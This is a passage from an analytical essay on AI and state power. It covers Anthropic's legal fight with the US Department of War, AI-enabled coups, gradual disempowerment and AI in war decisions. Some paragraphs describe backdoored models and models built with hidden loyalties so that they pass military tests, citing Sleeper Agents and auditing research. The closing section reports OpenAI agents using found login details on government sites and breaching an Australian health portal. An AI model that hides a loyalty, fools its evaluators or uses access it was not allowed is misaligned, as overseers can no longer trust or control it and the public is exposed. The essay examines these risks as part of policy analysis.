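Keeping several companies level with one another could prevent all this, but Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange it precisely, and a closer race would leave the companies less time to make their AI safe. She is more interested in two legal requirements, both of which would need a third party to check compliance.

One possible rule would require companies to sell any model they use internally. Governments could then buy the leading company's best AI, and so could its rivals, who could use it to speed up their own research. But if anyone could buy a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, criminals would benefit too. Selling only to governments and approved cyber defenders would be safer, but somebody would have to decide which defenders to approve.

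Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to have a different loyalty. That would deal with the double agents, but it would not settle what a model should do when the law permits something its maker thinks is wrong. Anthropic and the American government had already spent months fighting over that question.

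### Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, most of which neither side disputes.

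Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and hack enemies, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the department did with the model.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

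Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were contradictory, because using the Act would imply that Claude was essential to national security.

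Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Department of War up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres Anthropic relies on. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that evening.

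Hegseth's formal decisions in early March were narrower than his announcement. He made them under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the decisions in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who poses the risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
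| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| **Final ruling** | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| **Position now** | Set aside | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally ruled for Anthropic in March. The administration then removed the labels in that case and let federal employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In her August ruling, Lin found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

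Lin did not believe officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The government also conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion under the broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 Act requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law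 for deceptive acts of subversion and that any replacement for Anthropic would now have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Part of the disagreement was over whether Anthropic could do to the Pentagon what Musk had reportedly done to Ukraine. Michael's fears grew when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He thought the company might disable its software in the middle of an operation. Amodei had told the department that he didn't object to Claude's use in the raid, and Lin found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Both points are correct. Starlink's owner can cut off a customer in the middle of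 a battle, whereas an AI company that withholds its next model leaves the customer with one that slowly goes out of date.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

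### Would any state tolerate it?

Within days of Hegseth's announcement, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that Anthropic should have seen it coming. He calls international law fake because nobody can enforce it against a strong country. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he says, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He accepts that AI isn't that powerful yet. But if it is heading that way, he thinks either Anthropic will leave decisions about how its models are used to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

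The economics blogger Noah Smith reaches much the same conclusion from the state's monopoly on force. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argues that a state can't make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. He says that if one company alone controlled superintelligent AI, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth", and if several companies did, they would be warlords. Smith dislikes Hegseth's methods and is a friend of Amodei's, but he thinks AI companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

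Smith's argument applies to a company that could use AI as a weapon itself, the situation Cotra fears. Anthropic had instead put conditions on a sale. In Weber's terms, a state keeps its monopoly as long as it decides who may use force, and it can do that even if it buys weapons from private companies and some of them decline certain jobs. A gunsmith who won't sell to the police isn't claiming a right to police the town. The refusal becomes a serious problem only if the police can't buy guns elsewhere.

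In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, the investor Erik Torenberg (2026) imagines that a company invents the atomic bomb in 1945. It offers President Truman a version that disarms itself over cities, but keeps unrestricted bombs for itself. Few people would want a company to have that much power. But the story is alarming because of the company's private arsenal, and Anthropic wasn't keeping autonomous weapons for itself while denying them to the Pentagon.

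Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, replied that Thompson slides from predicting what powerful people will do to telling everyone else to accept it. He also thought Thompson's explanation didn't fit the government's actions. Officials who feared that companies were building private nuclear weapons, he argued, would regulate the whole industry and ask Congress for new laws. Instead, the government singled out the company that had worked most closely with it while signing agreements with that company's rivals.

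Thompson might answer that a state can act on its interests without its officials understanding them. That would save his prediction but make it very hard to test. The record so far is mixed. As he would expect, the government tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. But nine months later the company had neither given in nor gone out of business, and officials had continued to seek its help with Mythos. The government has also tolerated heavy dependence on SpaceX. States seem to tolerate independent suppliers that they need and that don't openly defy them. None of this tests Thompson's claim about AI that rivals an army, because no company has such AI.

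Democracy is a better argument than strength for saying that a state *should* crush such a company. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, points out that even a simple rule such as not targeting civilians requires judgements about who counts as a civilian. He thinks elected leaders, not company executives, should make those judgements. Wiblin accepts that this could be a good reason to end the contract, but he thinks democracy also requires that the government not ruin people for refusing to work on projects they oppose. He cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants.

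Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Smith quotes, doubts that companies should impose policy limits on the military. He thinks, sensibly, that the department should have cancelled the contract, explained why, and gone no further. By threatening to ruin the company, the department warned every other business to accept the government's terms or lose everything. Luckey's argument supports the cancellation but not the threat. The case for coercion would be stronger against a company that the state could neither replace nor safely leave alone, but even then Congress could set the terms in advance instead of leaving them to one official.

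### Law or force?

Both sides took their arguments to court, and neither used violence. The government removed its labels after Lin's first ruling. A state that recognised only strength would have had no reason to do so. Her decisions probably saved Anthropic from the most dangerous part of Hegseth's announcement, the order under which it could have lost its data centres.

But officials can do a great deal of damage to a company before a court stops them, and judges are especially reluctant to intervene in wartime. Anthropic lost business from the day of the announcement, months before any final ruling. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against interfering with military purchases "during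 an active military conflict".

The law has limited how far the government could punish Anthropic, but it has not forced the department to buy from the company. Neither ruling took authority away from the state. When Lin ruled against Hegseth, one branch of the American state restrained another, and Anthropic's protection depended on officials obeying her.

Hegseth could also give up Claude because OpenAI was ready to supply a replacement. If Anthropic had owned the only AI able to protect his department's networks, banning that AI would have left the networks undefended.

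## Governments that need fewer people

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them content. A government may eventually be able to replace its soldiers and officials with AI, just as Hegseth could replace Claude with another company's model. It would then keep its monopoly on force, and could even become stronger, but the people it rules would lose much of their influence over it.

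People could lose this hold on their government suddenly, if a small group used AI to seize power, or slowly, as the government needed them for less and less.

### When soldiers refuse

On 19 August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders tried to take over the country. They included the vice-president, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB (the security service), so they formally commanded nearly every armed person in the Soviet Union. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, stayed in its parliament building, with thousands of unarmed people outside.

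The plotters intended to storm the building early on 21 August. Officers of Alpha Group, the KGB unit due to lead the assault, refused to take part, and army commanders kept their troops back. Three men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but the assault never began, and the coup collapsed that day.

Reluctant soldiers also helped save a democracy in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided force. Members climbed over fences to get in, and within three hours 190 of them had voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out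 their orders passively.

Soldiers often go along with a coup. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. But recruiting people makes a plot risky. Suppose each recruit has a 5% chance of reporting the plot or refusing at the last moment. The chance that none of them does so is 0.6% with 100 recruits and 77% with five. Real people influence one another, so the true odds would differ, but a plotter who can use machines needs fewer recruits who might report the plot or refuse.

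### Three routes to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, and that can run robots able to do a soldier's job. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

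The simplest route is AI that openly obeys one leader. In one scenario, an army that feels threatened by a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers, and the president, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. When the president later gives an illegal order, the robots carry it out.

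A leader could create this danger without planning a coup. Presidents have a legitimate claim to obedience, and in an emergency people are less likely to debate at length how military AI should be designed. Military AI systems already leave questions of law to their human operators, so an army that removes the operators also removes their check on unlawful orders, unless someone builds one into the system. Loyal AI officials would also help a would-be autocrat, for example by enforcing tax laws strictly against opponents alone, which today takes many inspectors, some of whom would talk to a journalist.

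AI could also have a hidden loyalty. Suppose an AI company has replaced most of its engineers with AI that follows the chief executive's instructions. The chief executive tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models do the same to the generation after them. Later models eventually run the army's robots. The army tests them carefully, but they were designed from the start to pass the tests without revealing their loyalty. Cotra's double agents would work in the same way.

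Researchers have already produced simple versions of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when they said it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The results were more encouraging in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the one that could only chat with it failed. Neither experiment involved anything as complex as a loyalty that survives several generations of models, but the second suggests that auditors need much more access than customers normally get.

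The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. A few people who had it might design weapons and build them in automated factories, or hack robots an army had already bought. They might also use it for an ordinary coup. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell all those officers at once that the coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. Coups often work by looking inevitable, but the Soviet plotters' didn't look that way at their televised press conference, where the vice-president's hands shook.

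None of this requires a fully robotic army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

### Would safeguards hold?

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties into AI systems. It also recommends that armies divide command of their robots so that nobody can direct enough of them to stage a coup, and that they buy the robots from several suppliers who use different companies' AI for design. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's training data and code, and wants several bodies, including legislators from all the major parties, to have access to the most powerful AI so that they can check one another. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that each should have an off switch that the AI cannot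 override.

A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may be strong enough to remove these safeguards first. Davidson and his co-authors accept this, but think that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they happened to have the means. They also argue that some safeguards, such as a contract between a government and an AI company, cannot be changed without another party's consent.

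Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic tested that example within a year. One supplier's limit won't stop a government that can switch to another supplier. A statute would bind every supplier and the government itself, unless the legislature changed it.

It is also unclear what a law-abiding robot should do when people disagree about the law. The Soviet plotters claimed that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president was lawfully taking over, and soldiers had to decide whether to believe them. If robots follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, those people gain enormous power. If they defer to a committee of judges, the judges could stage a coup. If they interpret the text themselves, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought has no full answer, but recommends testing the rules against a vast number of strange cases before anyone relies on them.

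Sharing powerful AI can also help criminals, which is one reason some people want a single national AI project. Such a project could protect its models better than several competing companies could, but no outsider would be able to check those models for hidden loyalties. Forethought prefers several developers, and would accept a single project only if that were necessary to reduce other dangers.

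Robot armies may well be a long way off. Ukraine produces huge numbers of drones and has still been short of infantry. Generals also have good reasons to keep human soldiers, including protecting their own jobs. Still, the risk of military AI being openly loyal to a leader deserves attention now, because it requires neither secrecy nor a great lead in AI, only a vague, hastily written rule. A legislature can also prevent it easily by specifying in advance whose orders military AI must refuse.

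### Losing influence without a coup

A country could end up in much the same position without anyone plotting it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because people vote and protest, and partly because states need people to function. They think the second reason matters more than it seems, because no one has ever seen a state that didn't need its people.

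A government that taxes wages gains when its people are healthy and well educated. It has to avoid enraging the families its police and soldiers come from. It also relies on judges, clerks and officers, who use their own judgement in applying its laws. AI could make the government less dependent on people in each of these ways, and every step might look like an improvement. Crime might fall, petty corruption might disappear and permits might arrive in minutes. Ministers who preferred to keep people in these jobs would worry that rival countries were becoming richer and better armed by using AI instead.

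In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably and still vote. But politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, and the answers are too complicated for anyone to criticise without more AI. In the worse outcome, the state treats its people as a nuisance or a threat, and they have no way to change that.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a more economic version of the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They say that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can remove leaders from power. If AI does most work more cheaply, the first reason disappears. Drago and Laine are not reassured by the common reply that some jobs are safe because parents, for example, will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but a government that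 gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

The history of weapons shows that technology can change who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so in the Bronze Age a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, and as armies of foot soldiers replaced the chariots, power spread and inequality fell.

Governments are less calculating than this argument implies. Many pay for hospices and for the care of severely disabled people who will never repay the cost. Rulers who need workers can also respond by coercing them. After the Black Death made labour scarce, English peasants won higher wages and gradually escaped serfdom, but lords in much of eastern Europe imposed it more harshly over the following centuries. Being needed gave peasants bargaining power, though local politics determined whether they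 could use it. People would still be in a weaker position if governments stopped needing them.

### A tax example

A calculation shows how the government's finances might change. Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers receive 60 and pay 30% of it in tax. Owners of capital (such as buildings, machines and software) receive 40 and pay 15%. AI then replaces many workers, and workers' total income falls to 20.

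| | Before | After the fall in wages | After output also grows by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 100 | 100 | 133 |
| **Labour income** | 60 | 20 | 27 |
| **Tax from labour** | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| **Capital income** | 40 | 80 | 107 |
| **Tax from capital** | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| **Total revenue** | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| **Labour's share of revenue** | 75% | 33% | 33% |

Revenue falls by a quarter, although the country is no poorer, because income has moved to people who pay a lower rate. Output has to grow by a third to restore revenue, which would take about ten years at 3% growth a year. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, some people in Silicon Valley expect AI to bring growth of 20% to 30% a year. At that pace, the recovery would take less than two years.

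In the last column, growth has restored the government's budget, but workers earn less than half of what they started with. More of them therefore need help, and the government has no more money than before to provide it. Workers' share of its revenue has also fallen from three quarters to a third, so a strike that halved wages would cost the government 4 of its 24, down from 9.

If anything, the tax rates in the example understate how much revenue the government would lose. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), estimated that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%, but equipment and software at about 5%. With a 5% rate on capital, revenue in the example would fall by half, from 20 to 10.

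Government budgets also depend heavily on people. In the 2024 fiscal year, the American federal government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and 11% from corporate taxes. Some of that income tax was on investments, so the share from labour was lower than 84%. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes averaged 11.5% of revenue in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

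The fall in wages is much more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour's share of American output stayed at around 60% for over a century. Employees' pay and benefits, a narrower measure that excludes the self-employed, have fallen from about 58% of gross domestic income in 1970 to roughly 50%.

Most of that decline came before chatbots became widely known. At the average pace since 1970, a fall of 40 points would take more than 250 years. The example therefore describes a much faster decline, which AI would have to cause by replacing people across most kinds of work.

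Governments could respond by taxing AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue should go to the government for redistribution. In the example, the gap is 6, so a 3% tax would fill it only if AI companies' sales were 200, twice the output of the whole economy. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers, but tax officials would have to work out which jobs machines had replaced, including jobs that a new company never created.

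Raising the tax on all capital from 15% to 22.5% would close the gap without any such investigation. But capital moves more easily than workers, and countries compete to attract it. An international agreement sets a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies, but in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American ones from its main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

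### What oil states show

If a government taxed AI successfully, it would have a large income that didn't depend on most people's work. Oil states have been in this position for decades. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian.

Ross, a political scientist, tested several explanations for why oil wealth might hinder democracy. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less say in how they are governed. It also pays for police and soldiers. And an oil economy may not move people into the industrial and service jobs that help them organise. An AI economy could have all of these effects.

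Oil states differ from other countries in many ways, however, and some may have been authoritarian for reasons unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over long periods, using data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Many of their results even suggested that this reliance slightly helped democracy.

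Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the same data and found a break in about 1980. Before then, oil made little difference to whether countries became democratic. Afterwards, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person a year, and at five times the rate of those that produced at least $500 worth. Andersen and Ross attribute the break to changes in the 1970s, when governments in poorer countries nationalised the oil industry or renegotiated its contracts, and rulers began to receive profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

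This creates a problem for anyone who wants to tax AI. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect autocrats only once governments collected the profits themselves. A government that replaces lost wage taxes with a tax on AI companies gains the same kind of income. If it then pays people a basic income, they rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this outcome. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid it, but would give those companies a great deal of power and leave many people with nothing to live on.

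Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. Research by Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say there is still no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but see substantial evidence that large amounts of it stabilise authoritarian rule. Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), also concludes there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

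Existing institutions seem to explain much of the difference. In a study of 100 developing countries, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found signs of harm from oil when they left earlier institutions out of the analysis. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and it has remained one. Its oil fund was worth over $300,000 per Norwegian in 2025. Guyana had much weaker institutions when it began producing oil in 2019, but Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed its politics so far. Venezuela, the main warning, had been an oil-rich democracy for four decades when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. He and his successor used oil money to help dismantle the checks on their power.

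Drago and Laine suggest watching for when rich countries' revenues start to look like those of resource states. That would be a poor warning sign by itself. By their own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norwegians are among the richest people in the world and the Congolese are among the poorest.

Autocrats with oil money differ in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think that rulers such as Oman's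 built welfare states because they feared revolt. This is worrying because a government with police automated by AI would have much less reason to fear one.

The comparison with oil probably understates the danger of AI in some respects. Oil states still employ human soldiers and officials, and most Norwegians work in other industries and pay tax on their wages. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work. In other respects, AI is less threatening than oil. Citizens can use it themselves to read a budget or organise a campaign, and many own shares through their pensions in the companies that sell it. No country has yet had an economy in which most people had no useful work, so evidence from oil states can't settle what would happen to a democracy in that position.

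### Votes and courts without economic power

Some groups do well in politics without much economic power. Retired people, who make up about a fifth of the population in rich democracies, can't strike and usually pay less tax than workers. Governments still spend heavily on their pensions, largely because so many of them vote. Retired people also have working children and friends who share their interest in decent pensions, and their votes count because officials and soldiers accept the result of an election. Votes might also protect a whole population without work, but it would have fewer allies of this kind.

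Kuwait shows that voters can lose their parliament when the ruler doesn't need their money. Its citizens pay no income tax, because oil funds the state. They have elected a parliament since 1963, and it has often used its power to question ministers and force them out. The emir suspended it in 1976 and again in 1986, each time for several years. In May 2024 a later emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, and he met little open resistance.

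King Charles I of England also dismissed a troublesome parliament, in 1629, and ruled without one until 1640, when he needed taxes to fight the Scots and had to summon Parliament again. The emir of Kuwait has no such need. Kuwait was never a full democracy, since the emir always chose the prime minister. A ruler would find it harder to abolish elections in a country with independent courts and strong parties. Still, the comparison suggests that a parliament is safer when the government depends on it for money.

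Courts depend on other people even more than parliaments do, because judges have no soldiers. Judge Lin's rulings protected Anthropic because officials obeyed them. AI officials might obey judges more reliably than people do, since they wouldn't take bribes or fear for their jobs, but they might instead ignore every ruling that the politicians in charge disliked. That would depend on their design, so the rules for government AI would matter as much as parts of a constitution do now.

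Legislators could require AI in government to obey final court orders, keep people in charge of arrests, prosecutions and vote counting, and spread control of military AI among many commanders. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be stopgaps, because a country that gives up some efficiency may fall behind others that don't. This is a serious worry for armies and economies, but a country loses very little efficiency by having people count its votes.

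Citizens can best demand such rules while their government still needs their work and taxes. In 1641, when Charles I was short of money, Parliament made him agree that it would meet at least once every three years. He would hardly have agreed if he could have paid for an army himself.

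## AI systems that hold power themselves

Authority could pass to AI systems without any person or group taking it, unlike in a coup that uses AI, where some person still gives the orders. This could happen through delegation, where officials still sign decisions but can no longer check or reverse them, or through loss of control, where AI systems act against the instructions of the people who run them. Either can happen without the other, since a government can delegate its power to a system that always follows instructions, or be harmed by a system that acts against instructions but was never given any of the government's power.

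### A test for delegation

Ministers have always relied on advice they don't fully understand, such as economic forecasts, and they don't give up power by taking it. Three questions help to show when they have gone further:

- Can the government refuse the advice?
- Can it understand the advice well enough to find mistakes?
- Can it do the work without the system?

The system is a tool if the answer to all three questions is yes, and it is making the decisions if the answer to all three is no, whoever is legally responsible. Most cases will fall in between, and the answers can change without a change in the law. An official who wrongly rejects a system's warning has to explain why, while one who follows bad advice can blame the system. Officials may therefore come to reject a system's advice only rarely, even while they are still allowed to.

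The British Post Office scandal shows that a computer system's errors can be hard to challenge even when no AI is involved. From 1999, the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, reported shortfalls at local branches that did not exist. Courts presumed that computers worked properly and convicted more than 900 people who ran branches. The accused could rarely get the data they needed to prove the software wrong. The state always had the power to correct the mistake, but Parliament did not overturn most of the convictions until 2024, 25 years after the false reports began.

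### AI in decisions on war

AI can advise a government on whether to go to war, for example by forecasting an enemy's attack. The Economist reported in 2024 that an American special forces unit had built a system called Raven Sentry, which predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with about 70% accuracy. A leader considering a first strike would want such a forecast but can't check it in advance, and if the leader strikes, nobody will know whether the enemy would have attacked.

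Governments sometimes discover such mistakes afterwards. Political scientists call a state's ability to examine past decisions and change its procedures as a result "institutional learning". Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war, led by John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives. The government then reviewed how information and advice reach ministers.

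AI could make an inquiry like Chilcot's into the Iraq War much harder. If a decision relied heavily on a system's assessment and nobody can explain how the system reached it, investigators won't know what to fix. Departments may also feed their systems' output to one another, so an early error travels upwards while each office assumes another has checked it. Because the systems are usually right, managers may allow less time for checking and eventually cut the staff who did it. A model trained on records of past wars may also be biased towards what states did in those wars, even when circumstances have changed.

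This is a forecast, and no government is known to have lost its ability to learn in this way. AI could even help an inquiry, because investigators can rerun a stored model with different evidence to see what would have changed its answer. The Chilcot inquiry could not test Tony Blair's decisions like this. Investigators can do it only if the government has kept the model and the data, so a legislature would have to require that beforehand.

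The 2026 war on Iran offers evidence about using AI to choose targets, though much of it is disputed. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

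Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

About 85 officers working twelve-hour shifts could check a thousand targets in a day if one officer spent an hour on each. The American armed forces could easily supply that many, so the pace of one target every 86 seconds does not by itself prove that people merely approved what the system suggested. Outdated intelligence is also an old problem. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the American government blamed old maps.

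If the reports of ignored warnings are right, people could object, but nobody acted on their objections. The evidence is a little clearer on whether the Pentagon could work without the system. Trump's ban on Anthropic's products, issued the day before the war began, gave the department up to six months to comply, so it could replace Claude, but probably not immediately. The Pentagon therefore depended on a supplier, but that is far from showing that AI chose whom to kill.

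### The dispute over handing over power

In November 2026 AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Five days later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

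Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction works for driverless cars, because legislators can change the traffic laws or ban the cars. It works less well inside a government, where much of governing consists of tasks such as assessing tax bills, refusing visas and choosing military targets. A system that did enough of these tasks would be doing a large part of the state's work. Whether people could take the work back matters more than whether it counts as a task. Altman and Wang's position has a similar gap, since an official who signs everything a system recommends is still formally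 in charge.

The best argument for handing some decisions to AI is that it might make fewer deadly mistakes than people do. If it did, a government that ignored it would let more people die. But that is a reason to take its advice seriously, which a government can do while keeping the ability to reject it.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that some of its AI agents had used American government websites in unauthorised ways. Bacon (2026) reports for CNN, in *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, that agents used login details they had found online to access public Census Bureau data. Agents also took public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and shared it on another website. Huamani and Burke (2026) report, in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government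 websites*, that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC login details, seen non-public information or changed anything at the SEC.

Agents also tried and failed to get into an Education Department website on 17 June, according to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research lab Transluce. The agents appear to have been looking up school statistics to answer a question from a standard test of web research. Transluce told the department about the attempt on 25 September, and the department said it had found no effect on its systems.

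Accounts differ on who noticed the activity. OpenAI said its own review uncovered it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, says that OpenAI missed the intrusions and Transluce found them. Transluce says it gave OpenAI new details about some activity that was already known.

A more serious case happened in June, when one of OpenAI's agents broke into the online portal of Australia's public health system, Medicare, as the prime minister announced in September. CNN called it the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

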